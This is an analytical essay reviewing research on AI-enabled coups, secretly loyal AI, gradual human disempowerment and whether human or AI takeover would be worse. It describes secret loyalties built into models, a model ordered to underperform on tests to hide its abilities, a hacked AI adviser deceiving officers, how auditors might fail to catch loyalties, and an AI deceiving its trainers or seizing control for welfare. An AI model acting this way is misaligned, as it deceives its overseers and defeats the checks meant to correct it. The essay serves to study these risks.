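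Filan pointed out that a plotter would also have to spread the AI more widely than he otherwise would. Davidson accepted this. If several companies supplied the army, a plotter would want to get his own systems into it faster than the others did, and someone afraid of misaligned AI would be reluctant to do that. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the plotter being careful.

### Better AI than anyone else has

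AI with a singular or secret loyalty is most dangerous once the government or army uses it. The third risk factor, exclusive access to the most capable AI, could matter before then. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company may have enough computing power for about 10²³ basic operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker. Each could work all 8,760 hours in a year, nearly five times as many as an average American worker, so together they could do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people.

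The equivalent of about 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. The high estimate is 2,500 times that number, and the low one is a quarter of it. At the low end, one company could far outdo any single rival in weapons research, but it could not outthink the rest of the world combined unless its AI was also much more skilled than human researchers. Davidson and colleagues expect its AI to be that skilled, and find the higher estimates more plausible.

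They describe two ways in which access could narrow. A few projects might pull ahead of the others, a possibility that other researchers dispute, and then a few people might take control inside those projects. Companies have good reasons to keep AI that can design weapons away from the public and from most of their own staff. A chief executive could claim to need unrestricted access to do his job, and a head of state could cite national security. Either leader might even order a secretly loyal model to underperform on official tests to hide its abilities from outsiders.

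The three risk factors make each other worse. A president with much better AI than his opponents could ask it how to get a suspicious legislature to approve loyal robots. A chief executive whose AI staff openly obey him can have them build secret loyalties into the models he sells. Davidson and colleagues illustrate how the factors might combine with a fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves, whom the US government puts in charge of a single national AI project in 2030. At each stage, Reeves could tell himself that he was preventing something worse. He first replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later, fearing what the Pentagon will do with the technology, he has them make every new system secretly loyal to him. When the president moves to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots.

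### Who would take which route

A plotter might use the state's own automated forces, build new ones in secret, or dismantle checks on his power from inside the government. Using the army's machines would be easiest for a head of state or senior commander, who can give them orders openly. An executive at a leading AI company is the most likely person to make the machines secretly loyal to himself, though *AI-enabled coups* also considers government officials, senior employees and foreign spies. Anyone with a large enough lead in hacking could take over some of the machines and disable the rest. The paper's example is a president who, with a few officials, has kept the best hacking tools from everyone else.

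Building a private army normally takes years and involves thousands of people, some of whom would reveal the plan. AI could design the weapons and run the factories without them. Davidson and colleagues think a head of state or a senior officer might build one by abusing military procurement, perhaps under the pretext of equipping a personal guard. A chief executive could instead build an enormous civilian industry and convert it to weapons production only when the government tried to break up the company. They find it less plausible that an executive would secretly plan to build an army from the start.

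A head of state can seize power by dismantling checks from within office. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they have become rarer, and political scientists now worry more about leaders who weaken courts and legislatures step by step. On AXRP, Davidson gave the example of Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour could let a leader monitor and prosecute opponents on a much larger scale. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a conventional coup on the night it happens, but it is harder to say when officials should refuse to help a leader who weakens checks gradually, because each step may look like normal government.

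AI could also help ordinary military coups. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, most officers consult the same AI adviser. A few generals hack it so that it tells all these officers at once that the army supports the coup and that the coup has already succeeded. This resembles the Ghanaian radio announcement, except that each officer hears the message privately from an adviser he trusts, so he may never learn that his colleagues have doubts.

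There is little precedent for a company seizing a state. Davidson could think of American firms that had arranged coups in poor countries, famously a fruit company, but he could not think of an arms manufacturer that had staged one with its own weapons. An arms manufacturer would need soldiers to use the weapons and would have to conspire with rival suppliers. If one company's AI designed and operated most of an army's weapons, that would remove both obstacles. The company would probably still have better AI than the president, but it would have to hide its AI's loyalties, while the president could argue publicly for AI that was loyal to him.

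The route through a head of state therefore requires the fewest new inventions, and it follows a pattern that has already ended democracies. Davidson thinks the risk is very large in autocracies such as China and Russia, where the ruler has already completed at least half the steps. He admitted that it sometimes feels a bit hopeless. AI might entrench an existing ruler there without anything most people would recognise as a coup.

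### Would other people's AI stop them?

Davidson and colleagues accept that it would be hard for a small group to take over a country if everybody had access to the same AI capabilities, since AI should also help people defend a government. But they argue that plotters might have much better AI than anyone else, or might control the AI that has legal authority and weapons. In the second case, a legislature's AI could warn it that the president was planning a coup and draft a court order, but the legislature couldn't install its AI in the robots the president controlled.

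This reply is much stronger after the army has deployed obedient machines than before. While a leader is still trying to get them approved, opponents with good AI could find the flaw in the command structure and tell the public. Rival companies could likewise expose a chief executive's secret loyalties. Defenders would therefore have several years in which their own AI could be useful, provided they still had access to it, but the objection doesn't refute the threat.

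### Cautious armies and careful auditors

Armies have good reasons to be slow to hand weapons to machines that might malfunction or be hacked by an enemy. *AI-enabled coups* predicts that competition would overcome this caution if rapid AI progress made existing weapons obsolete, and that generals might dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 30% chance of a G20 country fielding a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030. That would be an important step, but one such system is very far from an army that could take over a capital.

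Davidson himself raised a more practical difficulty on AXRP. A company might find it extremely hard to ensure that an entire automated army would ultimately obey it, and might not know in advance whether it had succeeded. A real automated army would contain hundreds of different AI systems controlling different kinds of equipment, and the designs would be checked by contractors and by military security staff who already look out for Chinese interference. A president would find it easier, since he could ask for a chain of command that ended with him.

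Auditors might also catch a secret loyalty by testing a model in a huge range of situations, examining its internal workings, or searching its training data for signs of tampering. 80,000 Hours says detection may turn out to be easy but that it wouldn't count on that, because a company could refuse auditors the access they need or have far more sophisticated AI than they do.

However, Davidson pointed out that if anyone keeps a copy of the model, auditors could use a new test to expose the loyalty five years later. The plotter would have to destroy the evidence or seize power before such a test existed. He thinks that for much of the period when AI is improving fastest, the company's own AI might advise that the plot would probably be discovered. Uncertainty about being caught could be enough to deter a rich executive with a comfortable life, but it would do little to deter a president who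 had broken no law and had nothing to hide.

### Capabilities that nobody has demonstrated

Davidson and colleagues say that all three risk factors depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025, but note that many researchers and industry leaders considered such AI plausible within five or ten years. Other experts expected it to take longer. In a 2023 survey cited by 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast of AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the full automation of all jobs at 2116.

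Some of the relevant abilities seem to be arriving sooner than others. On AXRP, Davidson recalled an experiment in which an AI researched the users of a Reddit debating forum and wrote comments meant to change their minds. He remembered it scoring near the top percentile for persuasiveness, which surprised him. The researchers were not expected to publish the study. He thought political strategy would take longer than coding or mathematics, because developers can check a proof automatically but can't easily find out whether a plan to outmanoeuvre a parliament would have worked.

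How much this objection matters depends on how the group would seize power. A secret army designed by superhuman AI is the most speculative route, and someone who doubts that such AI is coming can reasonably ignore it. A president with an obedient automated army would not need an AI strategist, because the strategy would be, as Davidson put it, "just quite obvious". He would need machines that could do the work of ordinary soldiers, and enough of them to deter the remaining human soldiers.

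Later writers have taken the argument in different directions. The 80,000 Hours reading list includes *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* and *Secretly Loyal AIs*, which covers threats and possible defences. Hadshar now also looks beyond coups, and 80,000 Hours titled her 2026 podcast interview "why automating human labour will break our political system". Power could become concentrated without a plotter if people lose their ability to refuse because nobody needs their work any more.

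## The view that people could lose power without any coup

Rulers depend on workers and taxpayers as well as on soldiers and officials. Several writers think a democracy could decay without any illegal act if machines replaced all these people.

### Democracy as a passing phase

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made an early version of the argument in his 2021 essay "Is Democracy a Fad?". States have existed for about 5,000 years, and for most of that time nearly all of them were dictatorships. Democracy became common only in the last two centuries, and trends of that length often reverse. The democracies of ancient Greece and the witch hunts in Europe both lasted a couple of hundred years. Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer, so we can't conclude much from the historical pattern alone about whether democracy will last.

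Garfinkel added a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from voters and a lot to fear from revolt. Factory owners have less to fear from voters than landowners do, because a factory is harder to divide up than an estate and its owner benefits when taxes pay for schools. Industrial workers also live close together in cities, where they can organise, and governments have needed them for mass armies.

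Full automation would undo most of this. Owners would gain nothing from an educated workforce, strikes would stop hurting them, and a large class of people living on welfare payments might demand much more redistribution. Garfinkel described the period between industrialisation and widespread automation as one that favours democracy. He put the chance at about four in five that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than do now. He also warned that theories about why democracy spread are very hard to confirm.

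### Three systems that depend on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (January 2025) extended this reasoning from the state to the economy and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that all three serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. All three also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people's work and thought.

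In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour and about 70% is consumer spending. You can buy a coffee because you earn a wage, and farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because they want wages too. If AI did all this work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Employers also pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for software. Once people expect AI to take over a skill, fewer of them will spend years learning it, so AI will replace human workers sooner.

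Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might be richer than today, living on shares or state benefits, while AI systems made more and more of the economic decisions. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and food might become unaffordable even though entertainment was almost free.

Culture depends on people because ideas have needed human believers. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This has been a weak safeguard, since plenty of harmful ideologies have lasted for centuries, but it did limit the damage. If AI systems wrote, selected and discussed most of what people read, an idea could spread without benefiting any human, and could change faster than people learned to resist it.

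The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. This shows that AI systems can help reproduce a cultural pattern. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture could continue without human involvement.

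States have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight and staff offices, so even autocrats have had a reason to educate them. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy after two generations. A state that taxed AI profits and used AI for policing and administration would have less reason to invest in these. It could still hold elections. But the winners might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant, and voters might find the answers too complicated to challenge.

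### How one loss speeds up another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people use one system to regain influence they lost in another, they shift the problem instead of solving it. For example, voters could make the state tax AI companies and share out the money, but citizens living on those payments would depend more on the government, which would no longer rely on their taxes. If the state also regulated AI-made news and entertainment to protect people from manipulation, officials would gain more control over what voters hear about them. Giving voters more direct power would leave policy more exposed to whatever had shaped their opinions.

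Companies that profit from automation could spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising to remove obstacles to further automation. The tobacco industry influenced politicians and public attitudes this way for decades.

These examples show that harm can spread from one system to another, but not that it usually spreads faster than people correct it. Voters eventually restricted tobacco, and they used the state to limit working hours and ban child labour. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voters won those fights while employers and governments still needed them. That is plausible, but *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't estimate how strong any of these effects are. A commenter on the paper's forum version asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and named the discussion of oil-funded states as one of the few places that had them.

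### AI as a new kind of oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base their case on oil-funded states. Political scientists call a state that gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people a rentier state. Many such countries suffer from what the economist Richard Auty named the "resource curse" in 1993, in which a country rich in minerals does worse than countries without them. Drago and Laine think one cause is that the rulers have no financial reason to invest in their people. The rulers need enough roads and workers to get the oil to the port, but better schools would not earn them more money.

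Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentives. They predict that companies will first hire fewer junior staff, then dismiss the ones they have, and then replace managers from the bottom up. Talented outsiders would also lose their main advantage over the rich. An investor today can't easily hire a brilliant researcher, who is hard to identify and may not care much about money. But anyone with enough computing power could run copies of an equally brilliant AI system.

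Automation would change the government's incentives. In a hypothetical country, ten million workers each earn $50,000 before automation and $5,000 afterwards, when four AI companies make nearly all the profits.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Revenue from a 30% tax on wages | $150 billion | $15 billion |
| Company profits | $80 billion | $1,000 billion |
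| Revenue from a 25% tax on profits | $20 billion | $250 billion |
| Total revenue | $170 billion | $265 billion |

The government has become richer. Suppose it considers a training programme that costs $10 billion a year and raises wages by 10%. Before automation, the programme would bring in $15 billion in extra tax and more than pay for itself. Afterwards it would bring in $1.5 billion, a loss of $8.5 billion a year. If the government instead spent the $10 billion on power stations that raised AI profits by 5%, it would collect an extra $12.5 billion in tax.

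Bargaining power changes even more. A month-long strike by every worker would cost the government about 7% of its annual revenue before automation and less than 0.5% after it. If one of the four AI companies moved abroad, the government would lose 24%. Even a finance minister who wished the public no harm would therefore put the company's concerns ahead of the public's.

The example covers only revenue, and a government that has to win elections may fund schools because voters want them. Real resource-rich states show how much this matters. Drago and Laine suggest that we will know the intelligence curse has begun when state revenues look more like those of resource-rich countries than those of the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. The average member got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes in 2022. For resource-rich countries, they give figures of about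 30% from oil for Norway, a third from mining for the Democratic Republic of Congo and 75% from oil for Saudi Arabia. Norway and Congo depend on resources to almost the same extent, but Norway has saved over $300,000 per citizen in its oil fund, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. The share of revenue is therefore a weak warning sign on its own.

Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Drago and Laine still think few countries could copy Norway, and they expect AI to be a stronger curse than oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to staff its offices and army.

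Specialists disagree about how general the resource curse is. In *Politics of the resource curse*, Michael Ross finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer, though apparently only since the 1970s. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner point out that the United States and Canada industrialised partly on resource revenues while staying democratic. Oil money arguably also paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that AI revenue would entrench existing dictators than that it would turn established democracies into dictatorships.

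Even dictators sometimes share resource wealth with their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to only 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine answer that rulers with AI surveillance and cheap drones would have little to fear from one, and that a ruler who grants welfare to calm people can take it away later. Their prediction for autocracies therefore depends on machines replacing police and soldiers as well as workers.

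### Who would be in charge

Drago and Laine expect power to go to whoever owns capital and controls AI when labour loses its value. This would include AI companies, the governments of the countries where they are based, and the owners of land, energy and chip factories. In their best case, everyone lives comfortably in something like a richer and more static Norway, where a family is powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. In a worse case, a permanent aristocracy of AI trillionaires rules. Garfinkel also expected elites to benefit, and thought a return to dictatorship was likely.

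Kulveit and colleagues accept that a few owners might end up with the power, but also consider outcomes in which no person does. A company's directors might follow their AI system's advice because every rival does, and stop understanding the reasons for it. Ministers might do likewise. AI systems would then make the important decisions, and some might in effect own themselves. No AI system would have to want power for this to happen, and the overall result might be one that no human or machine had chosen.

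Rule by a few owners could therefore be a temporary stage. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that English landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, though, so their loss of power was closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

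### The same problem as a coup, or a different one?

People who group gradual disempowerment with coups think both have the same cause, that the powerful no longer need anyone's cooperation. Rose Hadshar uses this reasoning to cover coups and economic change in one 80,000 Hours profile, although 80,000 Hours ranks gradual disempowerment separately and lower.

However, a country can face the risk of a coup without the risk that its people gradually lose power, and vice versa. In a country that automated its army but little else, people would still do most of the work and pay most of the taxes, but a president with obedient drones could overthrow their government. In a country that automated its economy but kept a human army loyal to the constitution, a coup would be as hard as ever, yet over thirty years parliament might gradually stop caring about people who contribute nothing to its budget.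 Checking military software for secret loyalties would help the first country but do almost nothing for the second.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more sceptical that the threat is separate. The author finds one version distinct and interesting, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. If the systems obeyed their owners perfectly, a bad outcome would look more like ordinary power concentration, and if they deliberately sought power, it would be AI takeover. The author compares the distinct version to Paul Christiano's idea of civilisation "going out with a whimper", as machines get better at achieving what we can measure and neglect what we can't, but thinks even this version might be plausible rather than finding it convincing.

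Kulveit and colleagues disagree, because they think society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its instructions. Whether they are right depends largely on whether people who could see the danger and had obedient AI to help them would manage to act together.

### Could voters act in time?

When AI began to replace people, they could still vote to tax AI profits or give every citizen shares in AI companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people will stop earning wages but finds the economic argument unconvincing as stated. People could have other sources of income, and retired people already do well in most democracies without much paid work.

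The made-up country could afford to support everyone. Its workers lost $315 billion a year in take-home pay, which is more than the government's total revenue. If the government doubled the tax on profits to 50%, it could replace all of that pay and still have $200 billion left, compared with the $170 billion it had before automation. But the four companies would fight the tax and might threaten to leave, and voters would have to overcome that opposition with much less bargaining power than they used to have.

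Voters would do better to get laws passed early, while most government revenue still comes from their wages. But the problem is hardest to see then, because they might be enjoying their best pay rises in decades. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete.

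Drago and Laine are pessimistic about redistribution. They cite a history, *The Great Leveler*, which concludes that every large fall in inequality came from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. They also doubt that rich countries would pay a basic income to foreigners, so people in countries without AI companies could get nothing. This second point is harder to answer, because Bangladeshis can't vote themselves a share of American AI profits as an American majority might.

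International competition could also put a country that acted alone at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries gave up part of AI's economic benefits to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies could end up as those where people had the least say. This risk applies mainly to laws that slow automation. A country could automate fully and still spread ownership widely, which might reduce its competitiveness only a little.

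### Could AI speak for people?

If AI systems were aligned with their users, everyone could have one to look after their interests. It could read a thousand-page bill overnight, warn its user that clause 412 removed a right to appeal, and find other people who objected. Citizens would be much harder to fool or outmanoeuvre, even if they didn't understand every detail themselves. Kulveit and colleagues recommend something like this, as do Drago and Laine.

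Neither thinks an AI representative would be enough. It could correctly tell a citizen that the government no longer needs her, but that wouldn't give her anything to bargain with. The government might also have thousands of more capable systems working for it. A representative would be most useful before people lost their leverage, when its warnings could still affect an election, so it would be a good addition to early legislation but not a good replacement for it.

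A commenter on the forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* made nearly the opposite objection, arguing that AI able to automate the entire economy would already be dangerously capable, so people should worry about losing control of it before they worry about their jobs. This is a fair reason to give AI takeover priority, but it doesn't show that gradual disempowerment would be harmless if developers kept AI under control.

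### Would people put up with it?

In the most detailed academic criticism, *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes things worse but none that holds the process back. They mention revolt mainly to suggest that AI-equipped security forces would prevent it.

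Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that people respond to what they believe a technology will do to them, often well before it happens. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection from AI. Many of the people now threatened are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and radicals who want to stop it.

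He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union may cushion job losses through its welfare systems, while the Chinese Communist Party may keep tight control over how companies use AI. Disempowerment would then be neither uniform nor global. He uses "social singularity" to mean a point at which people's expectation of transformative AI changes society so much that the change redirects the technology, or even stops it.

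Jedlička is right that the process is unlikely to be smooth, and a theory that leaves out organised resistance is missing something important. But his examples don't show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and the writers had leverage because studios needed their scripts. He admits that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest. Competition between states could also narrow the differences he expects between countries. His paper gives good reasons to be less certain of the outcome, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of his alternatives are, and he says the paper is not a complete predictive model.

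### What the labour market can show so far

Labour's share of American GDP stayed close to 60% for over a century, according to the data that Kulveit and colleagues use. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a narrower measure, which covers businesses outside farming. In January 2026, it reported a labour share of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI can't explain most of that decline, because the share had already fallen a long way before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

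There is some evidence that AI is affecting young workers. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of other workers. The first version of their study, in August 2025, put the fall at 13%. This is what one would expect if companies had begun to cut junior hiring, the first stage that Drago and Laine predict. Two months later, the Budget Lab at Yale reported no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. The two findings are compatible, since young people in exposed occupations make up a small part of the workforce.

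None of these figures can test a claim about what happens once AI does nearly everything. If wages rise before they collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's model, healthy wages now are not reassuring. A falling labour share doesn't prove the theory either, since it can have many other causes. Employment data are more useful for judging how soon the problem might arrive. Kulveit and colleagues also want economists to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

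The political half of the argument needs different evidence about whether governments do less for people as they depend on them less. American public spending on pensions and healthcare has grown since 2000 while labour's share of income has fallen, and a crude version of the theory would predict the opposite. But workers still pay most of the taxes, so the American government does not yet have the incentive to neglect them that the theory describes.

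## Whether rule by a few humans would be worse than rule by misaligned AI

A coup or slow economic change could leave a few people in charge of the world, and an alignment failure could leave AI in charge instead. Longtermists deciding which risk to work on have to consider, among other things, which outcome would be worse.

### Why many researchers put AI takeover first

Misaligned AI that gained control might kill everyone, even without hating people, if it had a use for the land and energy that keep them alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects this outcome, and 80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover as its top problem.

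A human ruler would probably keep other people around, because most of what people want beyond food and shelter, even being feared, involves someone else. He would also share some ordinary tastes, such as friendship and games, so the future he shaped would probably contain some things worth having. And as long as people survive, the regime might reform or his heirs might be kinder, whereas extinction can't be undone. Several people on the discussion site LessWrong made these points in response to Tom Davidson's essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*.

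One commenter, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He expected developers to rely more on training that rewards a model for getting results, as OpenAI had done with o1. He thought this training makes AI more likely to take over and makes its values worse if it does. Another commenter recalled that several LessWrong users had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

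Another objection is that no human has ever had enough power to do without everybody else. Hitler needed generals and an inner circle, but a ruler with advanced AI could replace even his friends with machines that were funnier and more loyal. This is possible, but he would have to prefer machines to everyone he had ever known. A misaligned AI could wipe people out through indifference alone. The risk of extinction therefore remains a good reason to think AI takeover is worse.

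### Davidson's case for the opposite view

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he called a rough research note, Davidson (2025) tentatively concluded that AI takeover would be less bad. He first compared an average AI system with an average person, and thought the models of the time were more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors when these helped them survive and reproduce, and people still gain from bad behaviour that nobody notices. Developers reward models for being kind and can monitor their behaviour and even their reasoning far more closely than a society can monitor its members.

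Some experiments support his view. Commenters on his original January draft, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, cited a study of the prisoner's dilemma, a game that tempts each player to betray the other. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for human players. In another study, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reliably learned to cooperate, but groups of GPT-4o agents ended up betraying one another. These models are now old, and they had nothing to gain or lose in the games.

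A more basic objection is that a capable AI system would behave well during training whatever its goals, because good behavior earns rewards and keeps it from being changed. Davidson hopes developers can address this step by step, using systems they already trust to help check slightly more capable ones, but he admits that this may be hard once AI is superhuman.

The comparison should also be limited to the humans and AI systems that would seize power, because most people and perhaps most AI systems never would. Suppose we score values from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and scores follow a bell curve. Humans average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. AI systems average 60, with a standard deviation of 25 because we know so little about future systems. If only those scoring below 40 would take over, the humans who do so average about 35 and the AI systems about 26. In this example, the AI systems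 that take over have worse values than the humans who do, even though AI systems score higher overall, because their scores vary more.

Davidson gives a version of this argument and then partly retracts it. Whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and other people's freedom than on what they ultimately want. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system corrigible (willing to let people correct it or shut it down), but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good aims. A system might sincerely care about human welfare and decide it could promote welfare better if it were in charge.

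Davidson also doubts that AI would want anything alien, since he expects it to think in concepts that people recognise. Critics pointed to neural networks that learned the wrong goal, such as one that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify measuring rulers instead. This example doesn't quite refute him, because people recognise the concept of a ruler. But a recognisable goal can still be worthless, such as filling the universe with paperclips, so his argument also requires AI to care about things that are good.

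The hardest problem for his view, which he raises himself, is that developers may train future systems mainly on automated tasks such as writing software. This would instil drives that make the systems productive, like a dislike of wasted steps or of falling behind schedule. They might then devote much of the future to things of no value to anyone. He still expects them to keep some concern for people from the rest of their training, and to create a lot of value.

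### Who seizes power

Davidson's main argument about human rulers is that someone willing to overthrow a government and rule everyone is more likely than most people to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful. AI with strange goals might neglect people or kill them, but it would have little reason to torture them for its own sake.

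He adds that human rulers might make enormous mistakes when facing threats or dangerous new technology. An AI able to take over the world would probably be too clever to make them. He notes, however, that a human who listened to equally clever AI advisers could avoid them too.

The selection argument about a future ruler's character is strong for coups but much weaker for gradual routes to concentrated power. The founder of an AI company might end up immensely powerful because machines replaced workers and governments came to depend on her taxes. She would probably be more ambitious than most people, but would never have had to decide to overthrow anyone.

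In "Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors" (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that leaders with strong psychopathic, narcissistic, manipulative or sadistic traits contributed to some of the worst events in history, and that advanced technology could let such leaders do far more harm. Among other things, they proposed developing tests for these traits that candidates for powerful positions couldn't cheat.

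Althaus later considered beliefs as well as personality. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means necessary. It counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, though that figure doesn't show how likely a fanatic is to gain control of advanced AI. Althaus worries especially about fanatics because their ideologies forbid doubt, so they might refuse to reconsider however good their advisers were. Some also think that their enemies deserve to suffer. In a pilot survey he ran, 22% of religious respondents at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners.

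The importance of a small chance that a human ruler would create a terrible world depends on how bad that world could be. Suppose a good future is worth 100, so extinction would lose 100. Suppose also that 19 in 20 rulers would lose 20, while the twentieth would create a world as bad as the good future is good, losing 200. The average loss is then 29, so human takeover is much better than extinction. But if the twentieth ruler could create a world 20 times as bad, the loss under that ruler would be 2,100 and the average would rise to 124, which is worse than extinction. People who think that extreme suffering matters far more than happiness can therefore reasonably fear a human dictator more than an AI that kills everyone.

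### Would a secure ruler be mild?

Dictators today often jail and torture people to stay in power. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a ruler who could never lose power would no longer have this reason to hurt people, and that AI might create so much wealth that he could afford to be generous to everyone else. He might also have taken power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI. Davidson likewise thinks that a selfish person might behave better once nobody could threaten him.

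80,000 Hours considers these arguments plausible but not particularly compelling, and points out that even well-meaning rulers could stop caring about people they no longer needed. A secure ruler has less reason to be either cruel or kind, so how he treats people will depend much more on what he wants for its own sake. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes the same point, in a reply to critics, about anyone who holds overwhelming power.

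Abundance doesn't settle disagreements about what is good, either. Althaus expects that when nobody needs a job, people will argue less about how to create wealth and more about their ultimate values, where compromise may be impossible. A rich dictator who is merely greedy could give everyone a mansion at almost no cost to himself, but one who thinks heretics deserve punishment would still punish them. The argument that abundance would make a dictator generous therefore fails for sadists and fanatics, who would do the most harm.

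### How much one person's values would lose

Some people value self-government for its own sake. They would object to even the kindest dictator, but they should object to AI takeover for the same reason, since it would also leave nobody in charge of their own lives. If self-government makes up half of what is good about the future, even a comfortable dictatorship loses at least half of the future's value, whereas someone who cares only about welfare might say it loses a tenth. Valuing self-government therefore narrows the gap between the two outcomes, but it doesn't make dictatorship worse than AI takeover.

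A ruler might also change his mind for the better. If superintelligent advisers could discover what makes a future good, and he wanted to do whatever turned out to be best, a dictatorship might achieve nearly everything a free society could. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, 2025) reports that a surprising number of early readers believed something like this.

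Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree with those readers. People now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both help with almost any aim. Once technology has supplied them, people will have to decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Someone who wants to maximise pleasure will want a very different future from someone who wants to satisfy people's preferences. Two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Long reflection could separate people's values in the same way, even if nobody made a mistake. AI could help a ruler reason, but he might never ask it to, and it couldn't make him want to act on the answer.

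MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He now says 5% to 10%. This estimate covers all the ways humanity might survive, including dictatorship. If it is right, and the best possible future is worth 100 points, extinction would lose 5 to 10 points, and a dictatorship whose future was worth only 1 point would lose 4 to 9. By this standard, human takeover and AI takeover are much closer in value than they would be if survival were most of what matters.

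Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a simple model to estimate how much the number of people in power affects the value of the future. It assumes that most powerful people care about what happens near home, not about distant galaxies. A rare few, whom it calls bodhisattvas, want to fill those galaxies with flourishing lives. Equally rare rivals want to use the galaxies for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. In the model, the two groups split the distant galaxies between them, and the value of the future is the share the bodhisattvas get.

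If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a single ruler has a 0.01% chance of being a bodhisattva, so the expected value is 0.01% of the maximum. With 100 people in power, the expected value rises to about 1%. With 10,000, it is about 43%, because there is an 86% chance that at least one of them is a bodhisattva or a rival, and in those cases the bodhisattvas get half on average. Adding more people can't raise the expected value above 50%.

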